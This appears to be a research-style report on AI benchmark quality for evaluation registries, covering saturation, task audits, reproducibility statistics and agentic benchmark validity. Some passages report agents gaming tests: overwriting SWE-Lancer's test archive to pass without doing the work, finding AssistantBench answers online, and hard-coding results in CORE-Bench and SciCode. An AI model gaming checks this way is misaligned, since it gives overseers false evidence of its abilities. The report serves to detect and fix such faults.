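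Vals AI's September scores for GPQA Diamond give a gap of 0.015. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 0.084, so R, the gap divided by the standard error, is about 0.18. This gives an S of about 0.97, which is very high.

The formula divides by the square root of n, which is debatable because a textbook calculation would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would have made the largest ones look unsaturated almost automatically. For GPQA Diamond, dividing by n lowers SE to 0.023 and S to 0.64, which is only moderate, although the gap is still not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across all their benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.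 The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether one has crossed a threshold.

The index also doesn't distinguish a solved benchmark from a small one. On a 198-question test where the leading models score around 55%, the fifth model would have to trail the first by about 11 points for the index to fall below the "high" band. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79%. A maintainer therefore also needs to check the top score.

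Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The effect of age was modest and not statistically significant. Because many of the newer benchmarks were already saturated, a recent release date is weak evidence in screening that a benchmark is still hard.

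Some common precautions against saturation did not seem to help. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to be conclusive. Open-ended answers gave no clear advantage over multiple choice. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is a reason to favour them. Larger test sets also had lower saturation, but this is partly built into the formula, where a larger n reduces the estimated noise. Citations had no significant link with saturation once the researchers accounted for age.

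### Credibility as a proxy for quality

A benchmark's difficulty is useful only if its tasks are sound, because a model can also fail when the answer key is wrong. Inspect Evals addresses this risk mostly indirectly, by prioritizing benchmarks based on who made them and who uses them. Two large assessments can be used to test whether those criteria are a good guide to task quality.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most agentic benchmarks. It scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two reviewers assessed each benchmark, awarding 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. Benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only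 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for replicating their published results, and four more had scripts for only some of those results.

MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, came last with 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Yet companies reported the two side by side when they launched models, and Inspect offered both, so a maintainer could not have judged from popularity which one followed better practice. BetterBench, however, weights every criterion equally and does not examine whether a benchmark measures what it was intended to measure, so a well-documented test with a faulty answer key could still score well.

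Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, examined the tasks themselves with a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. One AI agent downloads a benchmark's files and arranges them in a standard format. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, reads each task's instructions, environment and scoring rules. It looks for three sorts of fault: the instructions leave out something the verifier requires, the environment lacks a tool the task needs, or the verifier rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. The verifier that rejects "$1,284.50" in the sales task would be an example of the third. The agent cites its evidence and grades each fault as minor or, if it makes the task unsolvable, major.

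Wang and colleagues ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported 14,024 major faults in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7% of the total, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share of tasks with a major fault varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 24 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% |
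| Images and other media | 37 | 24.7% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 42.2% |

These are an AI's judgements, and some are wrong. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If 73% held across the whole collection, and each flagged task had a single fault, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault. In a separate test, where the tool could also read transcripts, it found only 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently set out to fix. The true rate is uncertain, but even 19% is high enough to affect results. After Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.6% and the ranking of models changed.

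Nearly all of these benchmarks would have passed a check on their source, because Wang and colleagues took them from the releases of five leading models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. A credible source therefore does not guarantee sound tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also reports defects in two prominent benchmarks that people had already reviewed, and concludes that even several rounds of expert checking may not be enough. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) verified problems in five widely used benchmarks that they ran with Inspect Evals' code.

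Credibility may still be a useful criterion, because nobody ran the same audit on benchmarks from unknown authors, which might have twice as many faults or about the same number. Wide use may also help by exposing faults after release. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined, and users can at least allow for problems that are documented.

The differences between subjects are more useful to a maintainer because they suggest reviewing medical, professional and safety benchmarks first, as their grading is often complicated. This matters for a roadmap that favours thinly covered areas, which may direct volunteers to the subjects where faults are most common.

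### Who loses when reputation counts

Screening by reputation favours people who are already well known. A large laboratory's benchmark counts as credibly sourced as soon as it appears, and the laboratory can start its adoption by using it in a launch announcement. A doctoral student first needs a publication or outside users, but being listed in a well-known registry is one of the best ways to find users. The student may also have to pay to run a leading model, because Inspect Evals expects a baseline score. Reuel and colleagues admit that some of their own criteria, such as involving domain experts, are similarly harder to meet for researchers with less money and fewer connections.

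If more than two-fifths of benchmarks are saturated before they are two years old, a maintainer who waits for a paper to gather citations may also implement its benchmark just as it stops being informative. Waiting could disadvantage new methods most, since they have no established community to cite them. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that standardisation might stifle innovation in evaluation.

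The maintainers justify these rules by their limited time. Abbas and colleagues report that judging a benchmark's quality, credibility and usefulness takes careful analysis and often subject expertise. Anyone can check an author's affiliation or a citation count in minutes. The rules had exceptions for strategic need and for individuals with strong evidence, and Inspect Evals invited people to discuss an idea before building anything.

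This is a good reason to have a shortcut, but a weaker reason to rely so heavily on the source. The exceptions help only a little because Inspect Evals does not explain what counts as strong evidence, and newcomers lack the most obvious kinds, publication and adoption. Open listing has since removed the worst part of the problem, but reputation can still determine which listings get attention, review time or a recommendation.

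Cheap audits further weaken the argument from time. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, an audit of 50 complex tasks with five AI models cost less than $15. A proper review costs more because an expert still has to check the findings, but checking a list of suspected faults is much quicker than searching for them. Inspect Evals could accept such an audit, with the author's corrections and a complete run, as the strong evidence it asks of individuals.

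## Checking that a benchmark's results can be reproduced

After a maintainer chooses a benchmark, someone has to check whether the registry's implementation gives the same scores as the original. The usual method is to run a model that the benchmark's authors also ran and compare the two scores. The comparison is difficult because a model's answers vary from run to run and registries can rarely afford to run every task many times.

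### The 5% rule

In 2025, as Abbas and colleagues describe, contributors to Inspect Evals ran a leading model on each new implementation and had to investigate if its score differed from the published one by more than 5%. They were supposed to use the whole dataset where feasible, but often used a random subset to save money, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data.

Larger deviations were fairly common. Abbas and colleagues attribute them to benchmark authors leaving out details such as the temperature or the exact version of the model's online service. But testing on a small subset will also produce deviations when nothing is wrong.

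Suppose a paper reports 60% and a port scores 54% on 100 random items. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here that gives about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 10 points, so it runs from 44% to 64%. The published 60% is well inside it. The port fails the 5% rule even though its result is compatible with the paper's.

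The rule makes mistakes in both directions. If the model's true score is 60% on both implementations, a test on 100 items will still miss by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. If a fault in the port lowers the true score to 52%, the port will pass about 30% of the time. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 380 items. (These figures read the rule as 5 percentage points. If it means 5% of the original score, the margin here is only 3 points and a faithful port fails more often.)

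Even 380 items may be too few if they come in groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Models tend to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual standard error formula is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The formula is still accurate enough for a score of 54 out of 100. But for an agent that solves none of 20 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the result is certain.

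Agents often solve none of the tasks in a small test. In those cases, Inspect Evals required contributors to read the logs and check that the agent wasn't failing because of something easy to fix, such as a broken tool. For a small agentic benchmark, reading the logs is probably more informative than comparing scores.

### What has changed since 2025

The Register does not require an evaluation report, so a new listing may have no reproduced score. In a 2026 workflow, Inspect Evals asks contributors who do write a report to run each model on the entire dataset or spend $5 per model on computing, whichever is cheaper.

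Five dollars is enough to test many short questions. The workflow's sample report lists the cost of running two models on 100 questions each as $0.42. Agentic tasks cost much more. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on about 300,000 trials, or roughly a dollar per trial. At that price, the old limit of $100 would cover about 100 trials, and the new one would cover five. Five trials can show that the code works, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the scores match.

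The newer report format improves on the old rule by showing the reference score, the difference, the number of samples and the standard error side by side. In the sample report, a difference of 2 points appears next to a standard error of 4.9 points, so a reader can see that the difference means little. The report also lists the run dates, software versions and commands. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* pairs the report with checks on whether the benchmark's name, dataset and scoring are valid, which a matching score cannot establish.

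### How many runs are enough

Running each question several times reduces only part of the error. Miller separates two sources of variation. Some questions are harder than others, so the average depends on which questions are in the benchmark. A model may also answer the same question differently each time. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

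Var(score) = [Var(x) + E[σ²]/K] / n

Here Var(x) is the variance between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs shrink only the second term, E[σ²]/K, so Miller recommends raising K until that term is much smaller than Var(x), after which further runs make little difference.

To find K for a benchmark, Abbas and colleagues ran 100 random questions ten times each and estimated the variance within and between questions. Suppose the variance is 0.12 within questions and 0.10 between them. With one run, the within-question term is 0.12, which is larger than the variance between questions, so Miller's condition fails. With ten runs, it falls to 0.012, about an eighth of 0.10, and the condition roughly holds. On 100 questions, going from one run to ten narrows the 95% interval from plus or minus 9.2 points to 6.6, and further runs could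 not bring it below 6.2.

One run of 1,000 questions costs as much as ten runs of 100 questions, but would give an interval of only 2.9 points. A contributor with unused questions should therefore run those before repeating any. However, many agentic benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, so contributors can only repeat the tasks they have.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeats, even though this makes the answers nearly the same every time. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a true/false test varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeats can no longer improve it. The change may also alter the average score, which would make it unsuitable for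 comparison with the original.

### Which accuracy a port should match

Miller's formula treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool. This is the right assumption for judging a general ability, but a port is supposed to reproduce a score on particular questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; also known as NIST AI 800-3) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider class of similar questions.

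If a port contains all the original questions, the choice of questions is the same on both sides and cannot cause a difference. Only the variation in repeated answers matters, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(E[σ²] / nK). With the same figures as before and 100 questions, the two kinds of accuracy have quite different 95% intervals:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
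|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.8 points | ±9.2 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±6.6 points |

Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for checking a port than for measuring a general ability, but only if both scores cover the same questions. In the example of 54% against 60%, the published score covered the whole benchmark and the port's covered 100 random items, so the choice of items mattered.

The distinction also affects how people should read a leaderboard. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, gives results for GPQA Diamond, one of three benchmarks on which the researchers compared 22 models. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A significantly higher score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions therefore may not show that a model is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

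NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. The results also showed why no single number of repeats, K, suits every test. The AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on the task of reading a table than on the task of judging whether an argument was logically valid, so a maintainer would need more repeats for the logic task.

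### Comparing results question by question

A maintainer may also want to know whether a port preserves the gap between two models. The simplest method combines the standard errors of their separate scores:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This wastes information if both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison instead takes the difference between the two scores on each question, d, and uses how much those differences vary:

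SE(paired) = SD(d) / √n

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose model A solves 120 of 200 questions and model B solves 108. They both solve 96, A alone solves 24, and B alone solves 12. A leads by 6 points. The unpaired standard error is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +16, so the lead could easily be chance. The paired standard error is only 3.0 points, and the interval runs from just above 0 to about 12. The lead is now statistically significant, although only just.

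The paired interval is narrower because mostly the same questions are hard for both models. Miller calls this gain "free" because it needs no extra runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons the variation between repeated answers typically exceeds the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can still reveal much smaller differences.

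The same calculation works for one model on two implementations, with the original as A and the port as B. It is a better test than the 5% rule because it accounts for the number of questions and shows which questions' scores changed. But it requires the original score for each question, and benchmark authors often publish only the average.

### Harbor's parity experiments

Harbor avoids relying on incomplete published results by running both implementations itself. Contributors first run the reference solutions, which should solve every task. Some original benchmarks fail this test. For example, SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, had 15 invalid reference solutions and 9 tasks that timed out. Harbor asks contributors to propose simple fixes to the original authors, and to document and exclude tasks they cannot reliably repair.

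In the parity experiment that follows, the agent, model, tools, prompts and settings must all match. The agent version and model identifier must be exact, because a name such as "latest" may refer to different software a week later. Contributors start with five to ten tasks on each side, then do one full run on each, and finally complete three. If they finished all three runs on one side first, a bug discovered later could force them to repeat the work. According to Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)*, the Harbor team covers the model costs, which makes the requirement easier to meet for contributors without a budget.

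The version that a port is compared with depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark already supports one of Harbor's agents, the contributor can run it unchanged. If it has its own agent, the contributor moves that agent into Harbor. Many older benchmarks only send a model a question and mark the reply, so the contributor copies the original code, adds an agent, and compares the port with this modified copy. Even if the two match, the port's score may differ from the one in the benchmark's paper, because an agent with tools can do things that a model answering in one go cannot.

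Harbor reports each side's mean score with the standard error of the mean, which it calculates from the scores of the separate runs, x₁ to xₖ:

SEM = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / k(k − 1)]

Every run uses the same tasks, so the ± figure measures uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, which is what a port should match. The raw scores must accompany the summary so that reviewers can recompute it and catch errors. Harbor's own guide, for example, gives 45.2 ± 1.3 for runs of 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1, but the formula gives ± 0.6.

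Harbor has two versions of the pass mark. Shi and colleagues require the two means to agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. The guide requires the ranges of scores to overlap, meaning neither side's lowest score is above the other's highest. The overlap test is easy to apply, but its result depends heavily on the number of runs. If the implementations were identical, chance would separate the ranges about 10% of the time with three runs per side, and less than 1% of the time with five. Extra runs can only widen a range, so they make it easier for a faulty port to pass. The standard-error test is better because standard errors shrink as runs are added.

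If the scores do not match, contributors first fix crashes and read transcripts. Then they compare the original benchmark and the Harbor port task by task, listing the tasks that the agent solved in only one of them. A roughly even split suggests chance, while a lopsided one suggests a fault in the port. Tasks that the agent fails in every Harbor run but sometimes solves in the original deserve particular attention.

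Each adapter also goes through three reviews:

1. A bot checks the format, documentation and code style, and whether the reference solutions pass.
2. One to three trained reviewers, whom Shi and colleagues call junior reviewers, check that the port is faithful, that its environment is reproducible and that the parity results hold up.
3. A senior reviewer, the team lead, approves decisions such as which tasks to use for parity.

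The reviews have produced more than 10,000 comments on GitHub, but the evidence available to reviewers is uneven. The parity experiment for CyberGym, a security benchmark, covered ten of its 1,507 tasks. Several other adapters have only indirect evidence. Contributors compared the original benchmark with an earlier port for Terminal-Bench, then compared that port with Harbor's, and small differences in the two steps can add up. AIME had no original agent software to compare with, so the team only checked that various agents solved about as many problems as expected.

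### One adapter's results

The Terminal-Bench team, which later built Harbor, published full parity results for its first four adapters. One was for DevEval, which tests models on several stages of software development, from design to testing. Terminal-Bench reported these scores:

| Implementation | Claude Code with Claude 4 Opus | Codex with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% ± 4.3% | 22.4% ± 4.4% |
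| Port | 21.6% ± 3.3% | 23.6% ± 2.3% |

The port scored 1.2 points lower with one agent and 1.2 points higher with the other, so it shows no sign of being consistently easier or harder. However, the error margins are wide. If they are standard errors, the 95% interval for the first difference runs from about −12 to +9 points. A very large fault is unlikely given these results, but a fault that shifts scores by 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

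Two of the other adapters appear to match perfectly, with both sides scoring 66% for SWE-bench Verified and 52.1% for AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps. For these, the team took the agent's work from its own runs and graded it again with the original script. Because no agent ran in the original environment, the identical scores show that the two verifiers agree, but not that an agent would have done equally well there.

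### Why honest scores differ

In 2024, Epoch AI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond at 55%, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. This is a useful historical case because chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Epoch AI's standard error of 3 points includes uncertainty about the choice of questions, which doesn't affect this comparison because both scores were for the same 198 questions. Variation in the model's answers could add a standard error of at most about 3.5 points to a single run, and much less to Epoch AI's average of 16 runs. A 10-point gap would therefore be very unlikely even if Anthropic had run the test only once.

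The remaining possible explanation is the settings. Epoch AI used the default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). It asked the model to reason step by step without showing it any worked examples, and gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. Any of these choices could have lowered the score, so both numbers may have been reported honestly but come from different tests.

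A contributor whose score is lower than the published one might keep changing the prompt until the score comes within 5%. The implementation would then pass, but nobody would know why the scores had differed, and the gap might return with the next model. It's better to publish the lower score with its settings so that readers can see the difference.

Differences in software can change scores even more. Batzner and colleagues cite two scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation harnesses. Sometimes the same metric name refers to different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For identical predictions by Llama-2-7B on the same text, one script gives 5.47 and another gives 8.79, because the first divides the model's total error by the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model splits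 text) and the second by the number of words.

### Records that could settle a dispute

An outsider needs to know a test's settings to rerun it properly. EvalEval asks developers to disclose how the model generated its answers, how much reasoning and output it could produce, which harness and version they used, how they handled long inputs, which test set they chose and how many attempts they allowed. An Inspect Evals report includes some of these details, along with the commands for repeating the run. A commit pin identifies the benchmark's code but not the model or the service that ran it.

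Every Eval Ever, the database that Batzner and colleagues built, stores evaluation results in a common format. Each record covers one run and shows who carried it out, including whether it was the model's own developer. It also lists the model, the service that ran it, the generation settings, and the scores with a definition of the metric. An optional file holds the individual prompts and answers. If two results conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both so that users can compare how the runs were done.

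The format can only record what evaluators disclose. On average across the 31 source formats, 23% of records include the temperature and 27% name the service or platform that ran the model. The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. This makes it useful for finding results that disagree, but it often lacks the details needed to explain why.

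Comparing answers to individual questions can reveal more than comparing average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. On three of the tests, averages alone would have shown a disagreement but not its cause. On a test of matching product descriptions, they could not compare the scores because a change in the order of the data had caused the software to select different examples. On a reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the local run produced real answers and a low score. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with random variation.

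*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish this kind of data by default. Its collection, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the text the model received, and also records the model's configuration, response and score. With such records from both sides, the dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have been settled quickly. If the model had chosen the right letter but written it in the wrong format, a reader could have seen that immediately. If the prompts had differed, Epoch AI could have rerun the test with the other side's prompt.

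Some evaluators already keep most of these records. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a system that stores the prompt, response and score for every question and links each run to the exact version of the code. But publishing all of them can contaminate a benchmark, and copyright sometimes prevents it. Epoch AI shows responses to only ten public questions from FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and withholds its logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright discussions. An evaluator could still publish a score for each numbered question without the text, and those scores are enough for a paired comparison.

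## Testing whether agentic tasks measure what they claim

Two implementations of a benchmark can produce the same score even when that score means very little. This risk is greatest with agentic benchmarks, which registries most want. Agentic tasks resemble the work people now give AI systems, such as fixing software or searching the web, and Mohl and colleagues consider them more representative of how leading models are currently tested. But an agent's score depends on the environment, verifier and harness as well as the model, and a fault in any of these can change the score.

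### Why agentic benchmarks are hard to vouch for

Many agentic benchmarks are small because each task is expensive to build and run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine of them, and four had 50 tasks or fewer. If a model solves half of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction, so even a large gap between two models may be due to chance.

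Environments can also change after release. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The broken tasks lowered the best open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

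Verifiers are a further problem, because an agent can often complete a task in several ways and the verifier may accept only one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of cases the verifier had rejected acceptable work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. WebArena, a set of website tasks, wrongly rejected 21.7% of the attempts in its sample, while the reviewers found no errors in 24 verdicts from WorkArena.

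That review did not cover attempts marked as passes, but *Veritas* (2026) describes both incorrect passes and incorrect failures. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had verifiers that accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

The harness can change which model scores higher. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Online Mind2Web, another set of website tasks. Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

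Hardy and colleagues measured this effect using results from the same leaderboard. They define the reliability of a model ranking as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With n tasks and h harnesses, it is

Reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(nh)]

V(model) is the variance between models. V(model × task) measures how much the models' relative performance shifts from task to task, V(model × harness) measures how much it shifts from harness to harness, and V(rest) is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except V(model × harness)/h. On Online Mind2Web, reliability was 0.148, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, the gain was never more than about 0.10.

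The rankings were much more reliable when Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and harness as a single system, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. A registry can therefore justify a ranking of complete systems more easily than a ranking of models, and it should publish the harness next to every agentic score.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They studied 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, along with known faults, good practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 criteria in three parts:

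| Part | Criteria | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Tools, environment and implementation | The agent cannot reach the correct answers |
| Outcome validity | 20 | Methods of checking the agent's work | The verifier accepts equivalent wordings |
| Reporting | 13 | Openness, known flaws, statistics and baselines | The developers report the score of a trivial agent |

A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks only by using the ability under test. The sales task would lack task validity if the container also held a file with the correct total. Zhu and colleagues also count impossible tasks as failures of task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity when its verifier passes a task if and only if the agent solved it. The test script that rejects "$1,284.50" fails this condition. Only some of the 20 outcome criteria apply to any one benchmark,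 because they depend on whether the verifier compares text, runs code, inspects the final state of a database or uses a language model as a judge.

SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance software work, failed on task validity. Its developers stored the test files in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could reach. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, so it could replace the real tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing the work.

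KernelBench failed on outcome validity. Models must write fast programs for graphics processors, and a verifier runs each program and a correct reference on random inputs and compares the results. The verifier changed the numbers in the inputs but never their dimensions or memory layout. Programs that would have failed on other inputs therefore passed, which inflated the share judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

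Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Developers had not acknowledged design or implementation weaknesses in eight of the benchmarks. These results describe the versions available in 2025, and developers may have fixed some of the faults since. The checklist can also help before a benchmark is released, as it did with the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench.

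Reporting a trivial agent's score, which is one of the reporting criteria, would have revealed a serious fault in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, with little effort. Some requests in its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The verifier marks these tasks as passed if the booking records stay the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, passes 35%.

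A benchmark can do well on the checklist despite a serious fault, because each criterion is worth one point and Zhu and colleagues average the points within each part. SWE-Lancer met eight of the ten criteria for task validity even though an agent could pass every task by cheating. The division into parts is also somewhat loose. Zhu and colleagues introduce the free passes in τ-bench as a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings place them under outcome validity. A registry that publishes checklist results should add a prominent warning for any fault that lets an agent pass without doing the work.

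### UK AISI's requirements for new evaluations

Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what developers must provide before UK AISI adds their work to its private suite of tests for autonomous systems. The document is undated and uses the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute, so some details may be old. It explains the purpose of only some requirements, but the others are fairly clear:

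| Requirement | Problem it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Use Inspect and a standard template, and pass automated code checks | UK AISI's staff cannot run or review the code |
| Provide structured metadata and notes for maintainers | Knowledge is lost when UK AISI takes over maintenance |
| Include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters | The files enter a model's training data and nobody can tell |
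| Score every task automatically | Results depend on slow or inconsistent human marking |
| Supply a log of a model or person completing a task in each category | A whole category is impossible |
| Run a leading model and read the logs | Broken tools or service errors lower the scores |
| Test any custom tools, scoring code and downloads | Bugs or missing files change the results |
| Avoid encouraging unsafe, illegal or unethical acts in the real world | The test itself causes harm |

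These requirements would catch many broken tasks, though one completed task in a category doesn't show that the others are solvable. They are weaker against tasks that an agent can pass by cheating, because neither the requirements nor the recommendations include a check that the agent cannot reach the answers. SWE-Lancer's fault could have gone undetected unless an agent happened to exploit it during the trial run and someone noticed.

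Black and colleagues recommend but do not require several measures that the checklist treats as part of validity. They suggest fixing software versions and replacing live websites with static copies. They discourage using language models as judges, except to compare an answer with a known correct one. They also recommend asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier. Without those tools, an agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

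### What 21,730 runs revealed

Even careful code review can miss faults that appear only when an agent attempts the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for their leaderboard, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used Docent, a tool that searches transcripts with a language model, to look for faults that the scores did not show. Their main analysis covers 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench, which tests web research; CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published studies; and SciCode, which tests scientific programming.

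Some agents passed without doing the task as intended. On AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests.

Other agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. In roughly 40% of failed attempts, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or an unavailable software library. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the agents would have succeeded without them, because finding out would have required removing each obstacle and restarting the run from where it appeared.

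Instructions also caused problems. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, which some models took so literally that they withheld answers they had already found. The benchmark's instructions were also to leave the answer blank if the information could not be found, while the harness's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as a failure. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the verifier counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

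The most serious fault was in τ-bench's official code, which includes an agent that shows the model some worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues found that these examples came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard all the results. A parity experiment would not have caught the fault.

The leaderboard also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues could usually afford only one run of each combination, so they could not estimate how much scores would vary between runs. Some agents did not report errors when they exceeded a provider's usage limits, so the software recorded those failures as wrong answers. One provider switched to a different version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the service name, so earlier and later runs could not be compared.

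### How well AI scanners find faults

Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand whether a sample of Docent's flags were correct, but this cannot show how many faults the tool missed. In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues tried to measure both how often flags were correct and how many faults were missed. They built scanners, which are language models instructed to look for a particular fault in a transcript, and tested them on benchmarks from Inspect Evals.

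They began with the checklist's 30 criteria for task and outcome validity. Eleven were well suited to transcript analysis, and another eleven could benefit from it as secondary evidence. They excluded eight, such as whether the developers specify software versions, because other methods can check them better. From the suitable criteria they developed four scanners, which the sales task can illustrate:

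| Fault | Version of the sales task that would have it |
|---|---|
| Ground truth access | The container includes a file with the correct total |
| Tool failure | The command line stops working |
| Answer format ambiguity | The instruction does not say whether to include a dollar sign |
| Guessing vulnerability | The task asks only whether sales rose or fell |

People and scanners graded transcripts on the same scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means no evidence of a fault, and a 1 means inconclusive evidence of one. A 2 means a clear fault that does not seem to affect the result directly, and a 3 means a clear fault that changes whether the agent passes. Mohl and colleagues counted a 2 or 3 as a flag.

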